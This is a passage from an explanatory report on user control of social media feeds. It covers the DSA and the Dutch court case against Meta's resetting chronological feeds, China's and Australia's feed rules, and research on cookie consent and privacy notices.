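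Even with such an exclusion, the classifier would miss some posts about the illness and remove others that only mention it, and a platform could technically keep its promise by defining the topic narrowly. Trattner would address these problems by testing corrections over time, checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces how often it appears relative to a suitable baseline.

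Such tests are hard for outsiders to run. Kaplan and colleagues had to intercept the TikTok app's encrypted traffic, work out its undocumented data formats and reproduce its security signatures before they could copy an account. TikTok's own engineers could run the same comparison much more easily, on the topic sliders as well as the button.

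## The European right to a feed without profiling

TikTok and Meta offer most of their controls voluntarily, so they also decide how easy the controls are to find and how long they last. But the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that works without profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. Dutch courts have since had to decide what this obligation means on a phone.

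### Articles 27, 38 and 25

Article 27 applies to online platforms generally. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters its recommenders use, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. X publishes numerical weights, but Article 27 doesn't require this. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains that if a platform offers more than one way of ordering posts, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred option directly and easily on the screen where the ordering happens.

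Article 38 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. It requires them to provide "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that is not based on profiling (Council of the European Union, 2022). Because of the word "each", a service that offers a chronological home feed must also offer an option without profiling for any short videos it recommends. Other platforms have no such obligation under Article 27.

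Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) points out that the article never uses the term "dark pattern". The term appears in the Act's preamble, which covers practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect", so a design can be a dark pattern even if nobody meant it to mislead.

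These articles let platforms keep the profiled feed as the default. Article 38 also doesn't require a platform to discard what it has inferred about someone who switches, so that person may see the old recommendations again if they go back.

The European rule restricts the data a ranking may use, but it sets no objective for either the profiled feed or the alternative. A platform can still optimize for engagement without personal data, for example by showing every user the same list of the day's most-liked posts in the Netherlands. A ranking trained to predict each user's survey answers would not qualify because it is personalized, even though it might come much closer to what people say they want. Meta has met the requirement on its main feeds by offering posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The rule guarantees users something like this plain list, which has proved a weak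 alternative to engagement ranking, and leaves better-designed alternatives optional for platforms.

### A choice that did not last

Meta had offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, complained that people could hardly find them and had no way to keep them. According to its summons, summarized in Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), users who chose the chronological feed were returned to the profiled one when they closed and reopened the app. Also according to the summons, they had to go back to the profiled feed to read their direct messages, and if they set the comments under one post to chronological order, the comments under the next post still appeared in the profiled order.

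In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about Meta to the regulator in Ireland, where the company has its EU subsidiary (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). After talks with Meta failed that summer, Bits of Freedom went to the Amsterdam District Court. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to provisional orders, because the Netherlands was due to hold a general election on 29 October. About 9.9 million people in the country used Facebook and 8.2 million used Instagram.

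The judge ruled on 2 October, after going through the two apps screen by screen. The findings below follow the CADE Project's summary.

| Screen | Route to the option without profiling | Direct and easy? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Switch from "For You" to "Following" | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the Instagram logo | No |
| Instagram Reels | Behind a label, or visible only after swiping | No |
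| Facebook home | Through a separate menu | No |
| Facebook Reels | None | No |
| Comments in both apps | Switch to "Latest" | Yes |

For Facebook Reels, Meta pointed to a search page, but the judge held that searching for videos is no substitute for a recommender without profiling.

The part of the ruling about resets goes further, because Article 27(3) doesn't specify how long a choice must last. The judge reasoned that people have generally thought about choosing the feed without profiling, since it takes deliberate action, and that opening another part of the app is not a decision to undo that choice. If the app undoes it anyway, users have to choose again at every visit. The judge thought it plausible that they would tire of this, and called the effect "choice fatigue". Fabbri quotes the conclusion in *Ineffective by design* that resetting the choice conflicts with the wording of Article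 27(3) and infringes users' autonomy, which also makes it a dark pattern under Article 25.

The ruling ensures that this one setting meets two of the four tests of an effective control, duration and precedence. The choice lasts until the user deliberately changes it, and it overrides anything else they do later. TikTok's "Not Interested" button does not guarantee either. However, the judge accepted the claim about fatigue because it was plausible, without a count of users who had given up.

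The judge granted only some of Bits of Freedom's requests, and refused to make Meta label its feeds as "profiled", add pop-ups or disclose more about its parameters. The judge also did not decide whether Meta may leave functions out of the chronological feed, such as direct access to messages, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific request to that complaint. A platform could therefore permanently keep a user's choice of feed while making that feed less convenient to use.

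### Two weeks, three months and an appeal

The judge gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to make the option easy to reach on the screens that had failed. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Bits of Freedom had argued that two weeks was enough because X, Bluesky and LinkedIn already remembered such settings. Meta said the work would take six to twelve months and argued that the orders should lapse after the election, which would have been before it could finish the work.

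Meta then asked the appeal court to suspend the orders until 31 January 2026. Meta said the changes affected the core of both systems and needed testing as well as approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025) gave it until the end of December. The judges found it plausible that a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks. The judgment came the day before the election, and Dutch voters went to the polls with the old interface still in place.

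Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March while it fixed bugs. According to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing on 26 January. It still disputes that it broke the DSA and intends to argue the point in full proceedings, so the appeal judgment of 10 March does not settle what Articles 25, 27 and 38 mean.

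That judgment, by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026), mainly concerned urgency and penalties. Meta argued that the case was no longer urgent after the election. The court answered that stopping an ongoing breach is inherently urgent, and that 4% of users is a small share but a significant number of people. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, where Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum in 50 days, which the court considered too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's finances.

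Bits of Freedom lost a smaller point about the iPhone app, where a "v" beside "For You" opens the menu of feeds. The court accepted Meta's explanation that people commonly recognize the symbol as a drop-down arrow, though it mentioned no test of this in its judgment.

The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company was "confident in our compliance with the DSA" (Sterling, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). Meta has also argued that the European Commission and European regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. The Dutch government told parliament that it saw no reason to press for a European standard (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

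In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had filed for cassation, which asks the Dutch Supreme Court to review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The case was still pending in late August. Fabbri writes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may again get the same version of the feed as users in the rest of the EU.

### Checking whether a platform complies

Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether an app remembers a setting, and its *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes the difficulties. Meta introduced the changes in stages, and it regularly shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to see which works best. When testers came across an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it came from an experiment, a bug or a refusal to apply the orders to some users.

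By late August the group had concluded that Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders, but the two were still discussing whether Meta had complied on time. If leaving out 4% of users counts as a failure to comply, penalties running from 1 January would have reached the original €5 million maximum on 19 February.

Article 37 of the DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four audit reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024.

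The auditing firm EY said it had compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the options had an influence, but it did not say how large. For Facebook and Instagram, EY inspected the services and found the options "directly and easily accessible". The Amsterdam judge later reached the opposite conclusion about both apps. Meta may have changed some screens in between, but EY's reports on the two apps were nearly identical and give little sign that the auditors looked closely at how the apps differ.

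TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid, writing that it could not obtain enough evidence to determine whether changing the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion where KPMG admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite comparable problems of verification. This difference could encourage auditors who want satisfied clients to be less open about what they could not verify.

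Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods borrowed from financial auditing, which rely on the assumption that a procedure that works today will probably work tomorrow. Recommenders, however, change constantly as companies retrain and test them. An auditor can confirm that an option without profiling exists, but can't tell from the interface whether the ranking ignores the user's profile. The researchers propose simulating users and observing what the system recommends, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with copied TikTok accounts. Solarova's team had access only to the public versions of the audit reports, so the auditors may have tested more than these describe.

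### Whether people see anything better

The Dutch case shows that a law can make a platform preserve users' choice of feed when there is a determined claimant and a daily penalty. It doesn't show that anyone's feed improved, and Bits of Freedom did not have to prove that it would. The judge based the ruling on users' autonomy and their freedom to gather information, which resembles Ekstrand and Willemsen's argument that giving users control is a form of respect.

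For feeds to improve, enough people would have to switch and stay, and the new feed would have to suit them better. Even the regulator, the Commission, has little information on how many people do so. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 it invited tenders for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a recommender without profiling or change other settings. The new feed may also not suit them better. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, the content in Facebook's chronological feed was more civil but less trustworthy.

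Data from the Netherlands could help show whether the resets kept people from using the chronological feed. From January 2026, most Dutch users had a setting that no longer reset, while Meta was under no order to make the same change in Belgium or Germany. Some Dutch users also kept the old version for about two months. If many more people stayed on the chronological feed once it stopped resetting, the resets had been suppressing a real preference. If the number barely rose, choice fatigue explains little, and most people had either preferred the profiled feed or never looked for another. Meta should be able to make this comparison from its own logs, although the users who got the change later may not have been a random group.

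### Duties that do not depend on the user

Article 38 does not help people who never open the settings menu. Articles 34 and 35 can help them, because these articles require very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. One of the measures Article 35 lists is adapting the recommender.

On 10 July 2026 the European Commission applied these articles to Instagram and Facebook. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it took the preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission had reached similar preliminary findings about TikTok in February.

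The Commission found that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those that are on by default for teenagers, and that the tools do not meaningfully reduce use. It also found that parental controls work only for parents with the technical expertise, time and patience to understand them. The criticism that the time-management tools are easy to dismiss fits the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which time limits reduced use but users mostly could not lift them on the spot.

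Instead of better tools alone, the Commission wants different defaults and a different ranking. Its view is that Meta needs to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The last of these would change the objective of the main feed for everyone, which no right to switch feeds can do. (An American settlement combines the two approaches for teenagers. Meta will offer them a chronological feed and, by default, limit them to two hours a day unless a parent allows more, according to EPIC, a privacy organization.)

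The findings are provisional. Meta can still reply, and only a final decision could lead to a fine, which can reach 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The legal basis is also open to dispute. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan accepts that compulsive use is a serious harm but argues that an authority may punish a company only if the company could have foreseen how the rule would apply. The DSA does not mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimization. The Commission could have issued guidelines on how to reduce such risks before bringing a case, and Morgan suspects that its real aim is a negotiated redesign. In its case against X, the Commission took about seventeen months to get from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, it would decide on Meta around the end of 2027, before any appeals.

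Compliance with the narrower right is easier to check, an advantage that Morgan's objection points to. The Amsterdam judge could name the screens that failed and order a change that anyone with a phone can test, even if testing takes a lot of work. Nobody has said how much less engagement-oriented a recommender must be to comply with a broader requirement.

There is more guidance on minors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on Article 28, which requires platforms to protect minors with appropriate and proportionate measures. According to an earlier article on Verfassungsblog (2026), the guidelines cover several of the features at issue in the TikTok case at some length. In July 2026 the Commission was also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design for users of all ages. Such a law could explicitly name autoplay and infinite scroll, which would answer much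 of Morgan's objection. Engagement optimization would be harder to define because it is a matter of degree, and even X's score subtracts points for posts that people are likely to mute or report.

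## China's off switch and Australia's choice of opening feed

European law restricts the data a ranking may use but leaves its objective to the platform. China regulates both. Its rules took effect on 1 March 2022, months before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. They require recommendation services to offer an off switch and specify what kind of content to promote. Australia's Parliament passed a law in November 2026 under which the government plans to make platforms ask people which feed they want to see when they open the app.

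### Article 17 and the user's tags

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the rules together with the authorities for telecommunications, policing and market regulation. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated them as the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The rules cover feeds, search, shopping and the systems that assign jobs to workers.

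Article 17 lets companies comply by offering either a version that does not target the user's individual characteristics or a "convenient" option to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the company must stop the recommendation service immediately. The first option resembles the European option without profiling, and also lets a company rank by engagement.

Companies must also let users choose or delete the tags behind their recommendations. A tag is a label that a company attaches to a person, such as "considerable buying power", which it might infer from a phone model and a shopping list. Someone no longer worried about a friend's illness could delete the related tag and keep the rest of the feed, much as Trattner proposes. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act contains no similar requirement.

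However, Article 17 does not explicitly require a deleted tag to stay deleted, so a company could infer it again from the next week's viewing. The right to delete tags also works best on systems that use readable labels. A model like X's, which has no hand-written features, might have no "illness" tag for the user to delete.

### An objective set by the state

The Provisions also regulate the rest of the ranking. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to set up mechanisms for "autonomous user choice" and to present content that fits mainstream values on front pages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows. A user who turns personalization off therefore still sees a front page that follows the state's priorities.

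Users can decide whether their personal data affect the ranking, but they cannot choose its purpose. Other articles also restrict what companies can recommend, even to users who want it. Article 10 forbids companies from recording "unlawful or harmful information" among a user's interests or recommending content on that basis. Article 14 bans them from manipulating trending lists or search results to influence public opinion, although Article 11 requires them to fill those same places with approved material.

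Some of these duties could benefit people who would never use an off switch. Article 8 forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption, and Article 18 repeats the ban on inducing addiction for minors. The European Commission is pursuing a similar result through the Digital Services Act's general duties on systemic risk, whereas the Chinese text names addiction explicitly. It does not define an addictive model, however, so it also leaves open how much engagement optimization is too much.

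The fines are small. A company that breaks Article 8 or Article 17 first gets a warning and a deadline to comply. If it refuses or the case is grave, the authorities can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (less than $20,000), unless another law sets a different penalty. In the Netherlands, Meta faced a larger penalty for each day of delay. The Chinese authorities can also suspend a service's "information updates", a more serious threat because it would hurt any company that depends on new content.

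### The switch in use

Large companies complied quickly. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added an off switch, as did the search company Baidu, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app WeChat, according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. WeChat and some others also listed the personal information they collect and where they share it, to encourage people to leave recommendations on.

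Xiong Jie, an IT professional, tried the switches on Taobao and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and described the results on the Chinese news site Guancha the day after the rules took effect. The commentary is available in English from CSIS as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. Xiong welcomed the rules but doubted the switch would matter much.

One problem was that the switch was hard to find. Article 16 requires companies to tell users clearly about their recommendation services, yet Xiong, who knew what to look for, needed some time to locate the switch in several major apps. Xiong observed that a function most people cannot find might as well not exist, and suggested that regulators consider requiring "express permission" before a company personalizes anything, following the model of European cookie rules.

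The other problem appeared after Xiong switched personalization off. Zhihu's recommendation page then showed no more than three new items a day. Answers from many days earlier kept coming back, and sometimes the same item appeared twice on the first page. Posts from Zhihu's list of trending questions, which gets the most traffic, never appeared there. Xiong suspected a "slowdown", in which a company obeys the rule but offers so little without personalization that people turn it back on.

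One user made this rough count in the first days of the feature. Zhihu may have had nothing ready to replace a page it had built around personal recommendations. Whatever the reason, the user gets a poor page, and Article 17 sets no standard for it. Filling the page with trending questions would have fixed the shortage, but would also have replaced personalized engagement ranking with ranking by other users' engagement.

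Xiong also doubted that regulators could check whether companies meet their duties on algorithm design. An inspector who finds an illegal post knows at once that a company's screening has failed, but the effects of a ranking show up only in statistics collected over a long period from many users. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company has examined its models or only filed the paperwork.

Neither Xiong nor TechNode counted how many people used the switch or left it off. Both wrote in the switch's first weeks, so their accounts show how companies built it but not whether people wanted it.

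Chinese regulators are now revising parts of this framework. According to China News Service, in July 2026 they reopened comment on a draft revision of the general measures on internet information services, which are part of the legal basis for the 2022 Provisions. On 18 September the Cyberspace Administration published draft State Council rules on minors' use of the internet. The business outlet Caixin reported that these would restrict algorithms that induce addiction and bar companies from offering minors virtual companions. The draft on minors would limit what companies can do, rather than relying on users to make a choice as Article 17 does.

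### What Australia's Parliament passed

Australia already bars children under 16 from having social media accounts. Its Digital Duty of Care law also requires online services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks of harm. The government promoted the law with a plan for people aged 16 and over called "My Feed, My Way".

According to *My Feed, My Way*, the Prime Minister of Australia's media release of 8 September 2026, platforms will have to send new and existing users a notification offering two default feeds, one that includes personalized recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said platforms would be required to let people over 16 choose what they see when they open the app "and to respect that choice".

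The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), does not include the plan. It lets the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", defined as tools that let users manage how a service's design features work for them. The law firm Mallesons discussed this under the heading "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way" in *Digital duty of care*.

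The breadth of the minister's powers caused trouble in Parliament. An earlier version of the bill would also have let the minister add new categories of harmful content. The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026) reports that the governing Labor Party dropped that power in October after objections from the conservative opposition and the Greens. The power over tools survived, and the contents of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) show that the committee examined it in November. The September draft required the minister to take advice from the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, before declaring a design feature harmful, but not before specifying a tool.

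On 25 November the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The Greens supported it in return for a higher maximum penalty, which is now A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The 5% is the greater amount when turnover exceeds A$2.184 billion, so a company with a turnover of A$4 billion would face up to A$200 million. A court sets the actual amount. In the September draft, failing to provide a required tool counted as a breach of the duty of care itself, so a company that didn't offer the feed choice would face the same maximum penalty as one that failed to protect children.

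The amended law also aims to let people sue platforms for harm, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). That is unlikely to help someone whose only complaint is that an app did not keep their choice of feed, since they would have to show that the lost setting harmed them.

### What the rules must still settle

The vote settled the duty, the penalties and the minister's power to require a choice, but it did not itself add a new button to any app. Because the law has a 12-month transition, the notification is unlikely to appear before late 2027. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

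The government has been consulting on the rules that will specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work. Its public statements leave several points open:

- *Order.* The release says whose posts the second feed contains, but not how a platform must arrange them. A platform could still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement.
- *Data.* The European option has to work without profiling, but the Australian release sets no such condition. Experts in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* warn that a platform can go on collecting data about people who leave the recommended feed.
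- *Duration.* Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a "genuine and enduring choice", according to Cyber Daily's *Australia’s proposed digital duty of care bill* (2026). The rules will have to say what "enduring" means when a user updates the app, changes phones or taps a link that opens the other feed.

It is important to know exactly how long the choice lasts because Meta's chronological feeds in the Netherlands kept reverting until a court intervened. GeekRadar suggests a test anyone could run, which is to choose the Following feed on Friday and see whether the app still opens to it on Saturday.

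### A following feed is also a ranking

In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, media researchers Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) support the duty of care and more user control, but object to how the government presented the plan. They argue that a platform has no single algorithm to switch off. Besides recommending posts, it uses algorithms to catch spam, remove illegal posts, place advertisements and run searches. A following feed also has its own rules for what to include, leave out and show first.

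The September draft's definitions support them. Under the draft, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select and display material by reference to any information associated with the user's account. The list of accounts a person follows is such information, so on a literal reading a following feed has a recommender feature too. The draft deems every such feature to have "negative behavioural impacts".

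Angus and colleagues think the recommender's objective is what matters. They describe how YouTube kept its recommender but changed its aim for teenagers. Working with outside experts, YouTube reduced and spaced out recommendations of videos that are harmless individually but may do damage when watched in large numbers, such as make-up clips. Australians under 16 no longer benefit, because the age limit removed the accounts to which the changes applied.

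They also argue that a choice between two platform-defined modes gives people only limited agency. Feeds could favour the accounts a user loves most, let users name sources they value, or let them directly control what the ranking optimizes for. Bluesky already goes further by letting users share feeds they have designed. An expert in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026) similarly objected that an all-or-nothing choice doesn't accommodate people with mixed preferences.

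The first objection is correct, but it weakens the plan only slightly. A person who chooses accounts they follow over strangers' videos still decides where posts come from, even if software sorts them. The complaint about agency is more serious. Neither mode helps a user who wants recommendations with less anger in them, and a feed of followed accounts can still be full of angry posts if that is what those accounts publish.

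The law may be better than the slogan in this respect. The draft defines an empowerment tool broadly and lists control over "the kind of content that is recommended" as an example. It also lets the minister specify a tool by the amount or kind of control it gives. If the Act kept those words, the minister could require topic controls or a choice of ranking objectives without going back to Parliament.

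### Who should have to act

Other critics accepted the two modes but wanted a different default. The Greens and the advocacy group Teach Us Consent called for platforms to leave personalized feeds off until a user opted in, according to Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill*. The Macquarie experts also wanted the safer setting as the default, along with limits on what a recommender may optimize for.

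According to Rintoul's *Social media laws*, Wells ruled out an opt-in default. She said that many Australians enjoy the algorithm or find it useful, and that many will choose it, but that companies should have to offer them the choice. Platforms would probably have to offer it in a pop-up message, according to ACS's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out*.

In an invented example, an app has 1,000 users, of whom 300 would rather open it on the following feed and 700 on the personalized one. If the switch is buried in the settings, 5% of the people who want to change feeds find it.

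| Design | Users who open on the following feed | Users on the feed they would not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized default, buried switch that resets | 0 | 300 |
| Personalized default, buried switch that lasts | 15 | 285 |
| Forced choice, everyone answers with care | 300 | 0 |
| Forced choice, 40% tap a highlighted "personalized" button without reading | 180 | 120 |
| Following default, buried switch | 965 | 665 |

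Preserving a user's choice of feed helps only the 15 people who found the switch, so it mattered that the Dutch court also ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach. Xiong's trouble finding the Chinese switches mattered for the same reason. Requiring everyone to choose leaves fewer people on the wrong feed than a switch that is hard to find, even if they choose carelessly.

The last row exaggerates the advantage of Wells's approach over the Greens'. If companies had to start everyone on the following feed, they would have a strong incentive to advertise the switch, and users would soon see a large button inviting them to turn recommendations on. An opt-in rule would then work much like a forced choice, except that the company would pick the wording. The example also gives every misplaced user equal weight. Someone who thinks an engagement-driven feed harms the people it tempts, while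 a following feed merely bores people, could accept a rule that bores more people if it harms fewer.

Asking everyone to choose a feed does not entirely remove the need for a default, because people can ignore the notification described in the September release. Unless the app refuses to open until they answer, the rules will have to set which feed they get before then. If it is the personalized one, users will still have to opt out, and the notification will only remind them that they can.

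Asking users to choose a feed when they open the app has some merit, because that is about when the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is thinking clearly. But people open an app to see what is in it, and many will tap whatever dismisses the question. They may also never have used the alternative. Asking again after they have spent a month on each feed would produce a better-informed answer. The rules would then have to stop companies from putting this second question mainly to people who had left the personalized feed.

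If platforms do ask everyone, they will have records of how many people choose each feed when they have to decide, and how many keep it. A buried switch cannot supply that information. Under the September draft, the eSafety Commissioner could require companies to report on how well their compliance measures work, and could publish the reports. The counts would be most useful if the Commissioner also required companies to disclose the exact wording and layout of the question.

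## What happened when privacy was left to user choice

Since the late 1990s, websites have mostly handled privacy by disclosing what they do with personal data and letting people accept or refuse, an approach called notice and choice. Its record shows how much the wording and layout of a question can change people's answers. It is also a good test of the control argument's fifth premise, that users can do the work a control requires.

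### How reading became the user's job

McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) traces the approach of leaving privacy to user choice to the 1970s, when several countries, worried about credit databases on mainframe computers, adopted principles for the fair use of records. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, applied two of these principles, notice and choice, to the web. It feared that early legislation would stifle a new industry, so it asked Congress only for a law to protect children and encouraged other sites to publish privacy policies voluntarily.

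A company could write nearly anything in its privacy policy, but the FTC could take action if the company didn't follow it. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) argues that the policies would have meant little without this enforcement. He also quotes a 1998 report in which the FTC wrote that people could exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen".

The FTC hoped customers would compare privacy policies and companies would compete on privacy. That requires customers to read and understand the policies, foresee what a company might do with their data, and have an alternative service to switch to. McDonald and Cranor point out that someone can buy the same book from several shops but will find no direct substitute for Wikipedia.

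A 1999 American law required banks to send customers a notice and let them opt out of some data sharing. In one survey that Solove cites, 0.5% of bank customers had opted out. The rest may have been content or may have thrown the notice away, but under the law they all counted as consenting. About a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws on this model by 2023.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be given by a clear affirmative act, so silence doesn't count. Many more websites then began showing banners that asked visitors to accept cookies, the small files that let a site or an advertiser recognize a browser later.

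### What it would take to read the policies

McDonald and Cranor estimated how long people would need to do what notice and choice asks of them. They measured the privacy policies of 75 popular websites and found a typical length of about 2,500 words, or ten minutes of reading. They also estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year:

10 minutes × 1,462 sites ÷ 60 = 244 hours a year

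Reading the privacy policies of the sites they visited would have taken Americans about 40 minutes a day, when they spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming each policy for one basic fact would still have taken 154 hours a year. The time needed to read the policies was worth an estimated $781 billion a year nationally, compared with $21 billion for all American online advertising in 2007.

The number of sites people visit in a year is the weakest part of the estimate, because McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts and scaled them up. If people return to the same sites more than this method implies, the total of 244 hours a year is too high, but even a third of it would be 81 hours. Even Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, said she does not spend 244 hours a year reading them (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

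For *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Of these students, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Under the terms of service, NameDrop would share data with employers and the National Security Agency, and users would give up their first-born child in exchange for access. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

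No court would enforce the clause about the child, so missing it did not harm the students. Skipping terms that everyone else skips may also be a sensible use of time. But the students also missed the clause about employers, which resembles something a real company might do.

### How a banner's design changes the answer

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In one, some visitors saw a cookie notice that listed purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with every box already ticked. Others saw the same list with only the compulsory "necessary" box ticked. The table shows the share who accepted everything, out of those who either accepted everything or declined everything. The second row comes from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices to about 2,000 websites.

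| Where the notice appeared | Boxes not ticked in advance | Boxes ticked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot's client sites | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The researchers assigned the notices on the German site in rotation, so the two groups of visitors should have had similar preferences. The second comparison is weaker because Cookiebot's clients chose their own settings, but it covers about three million decisions.

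Neither column measures how many people want cookies. When a third group saw two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", more accepted than declined. The median visitor took four to eight seconds to answer, depending on the notice. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on the notice said it annoyed them. Of the 94 who explained what "Decline" would do, 28 thought it would shut them out of the site and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. Very few visitors took the survey, so it can't establish how common these misunderstandings are.

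In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined consent notices from five leading suppliers on 680 popular British websites. They checked whether consent took a deliberate act, whether rejecting everything was as easy as accepting everything, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions, and half had no "reject all" button anywhere.

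Nouwens and colleagues then used a browser extension to show 40 Americans a series of pop-ups during their normal browsing. Taking "reject all" off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. People never went past the first page in 93.1% of cases, and they chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 pop-ups. The sample was small, and most participants were young and well educated, so one might expect them to handle the pop-ups better than average.

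According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), the Digital Services Act's limits on dark patterns partly reflect these findings, though the findings did not lead to a reform of the GDPR. The Amsterdam judge later applied those limits to Meta's feeds in the ruling on choice fatigue.

### The control paradox

A clearer notice with fairer options would give people more control, but they might use it to take greater risks. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2012) compared privacy controls to seat belts, which may lead some drivers to take less care. People can feel safer driving than flying, although driving is more dangerous, because they control the car.

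In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions for what they believed was a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish half of the profiles, chosen at random. The second group ran half the risk of exposure but had less control over it. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

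Brandimarte and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the number of words written in answer to open-ended questions. They counted the words to check whether the second group had made less effort, since halving the chance of publication also halves the benefit of having a profile.

In another experiment, researchers asked 134 people about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Other groups could answer and then decide whether to tick a box permitting publication. Everyone who got a single box for all their answers ticked it. Some of them also had boxes for their gender, age and country of birth, and every one of these people agreed to publish all three, which made them much easier to identify. People with a separate box for each answer were the most willing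 to disclose.

Brandimarte and colleagues explain that participants controlled the release of their information but not how others would use it, and that having the first kind of control distracted them from lacking the second. They acknowledge that there is no objective standard for judging who revealed too much. Their evidence is that people responded to the feeling of control and hardly at all to changes in the actual risk. Placebo controls on feeds can similarly raise satisfaction, but these participants had real controls and used them.

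### Solove's argument that self-management cannot work

Daniel Solove, a professor of privacy law, thinks shorter notices, honest buttons and better education would not be enough, though a defender of notice and choice could promise them in answer to most of these problems. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argues that even well-informed, rational people could not manage their own privacy, for three reasons.

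One problem is that there are too many companies for a person to judge, even if they could judge any single one perfectly well. Asking for explicit consent makes this worse, because every company must then interrupt the user to get it.

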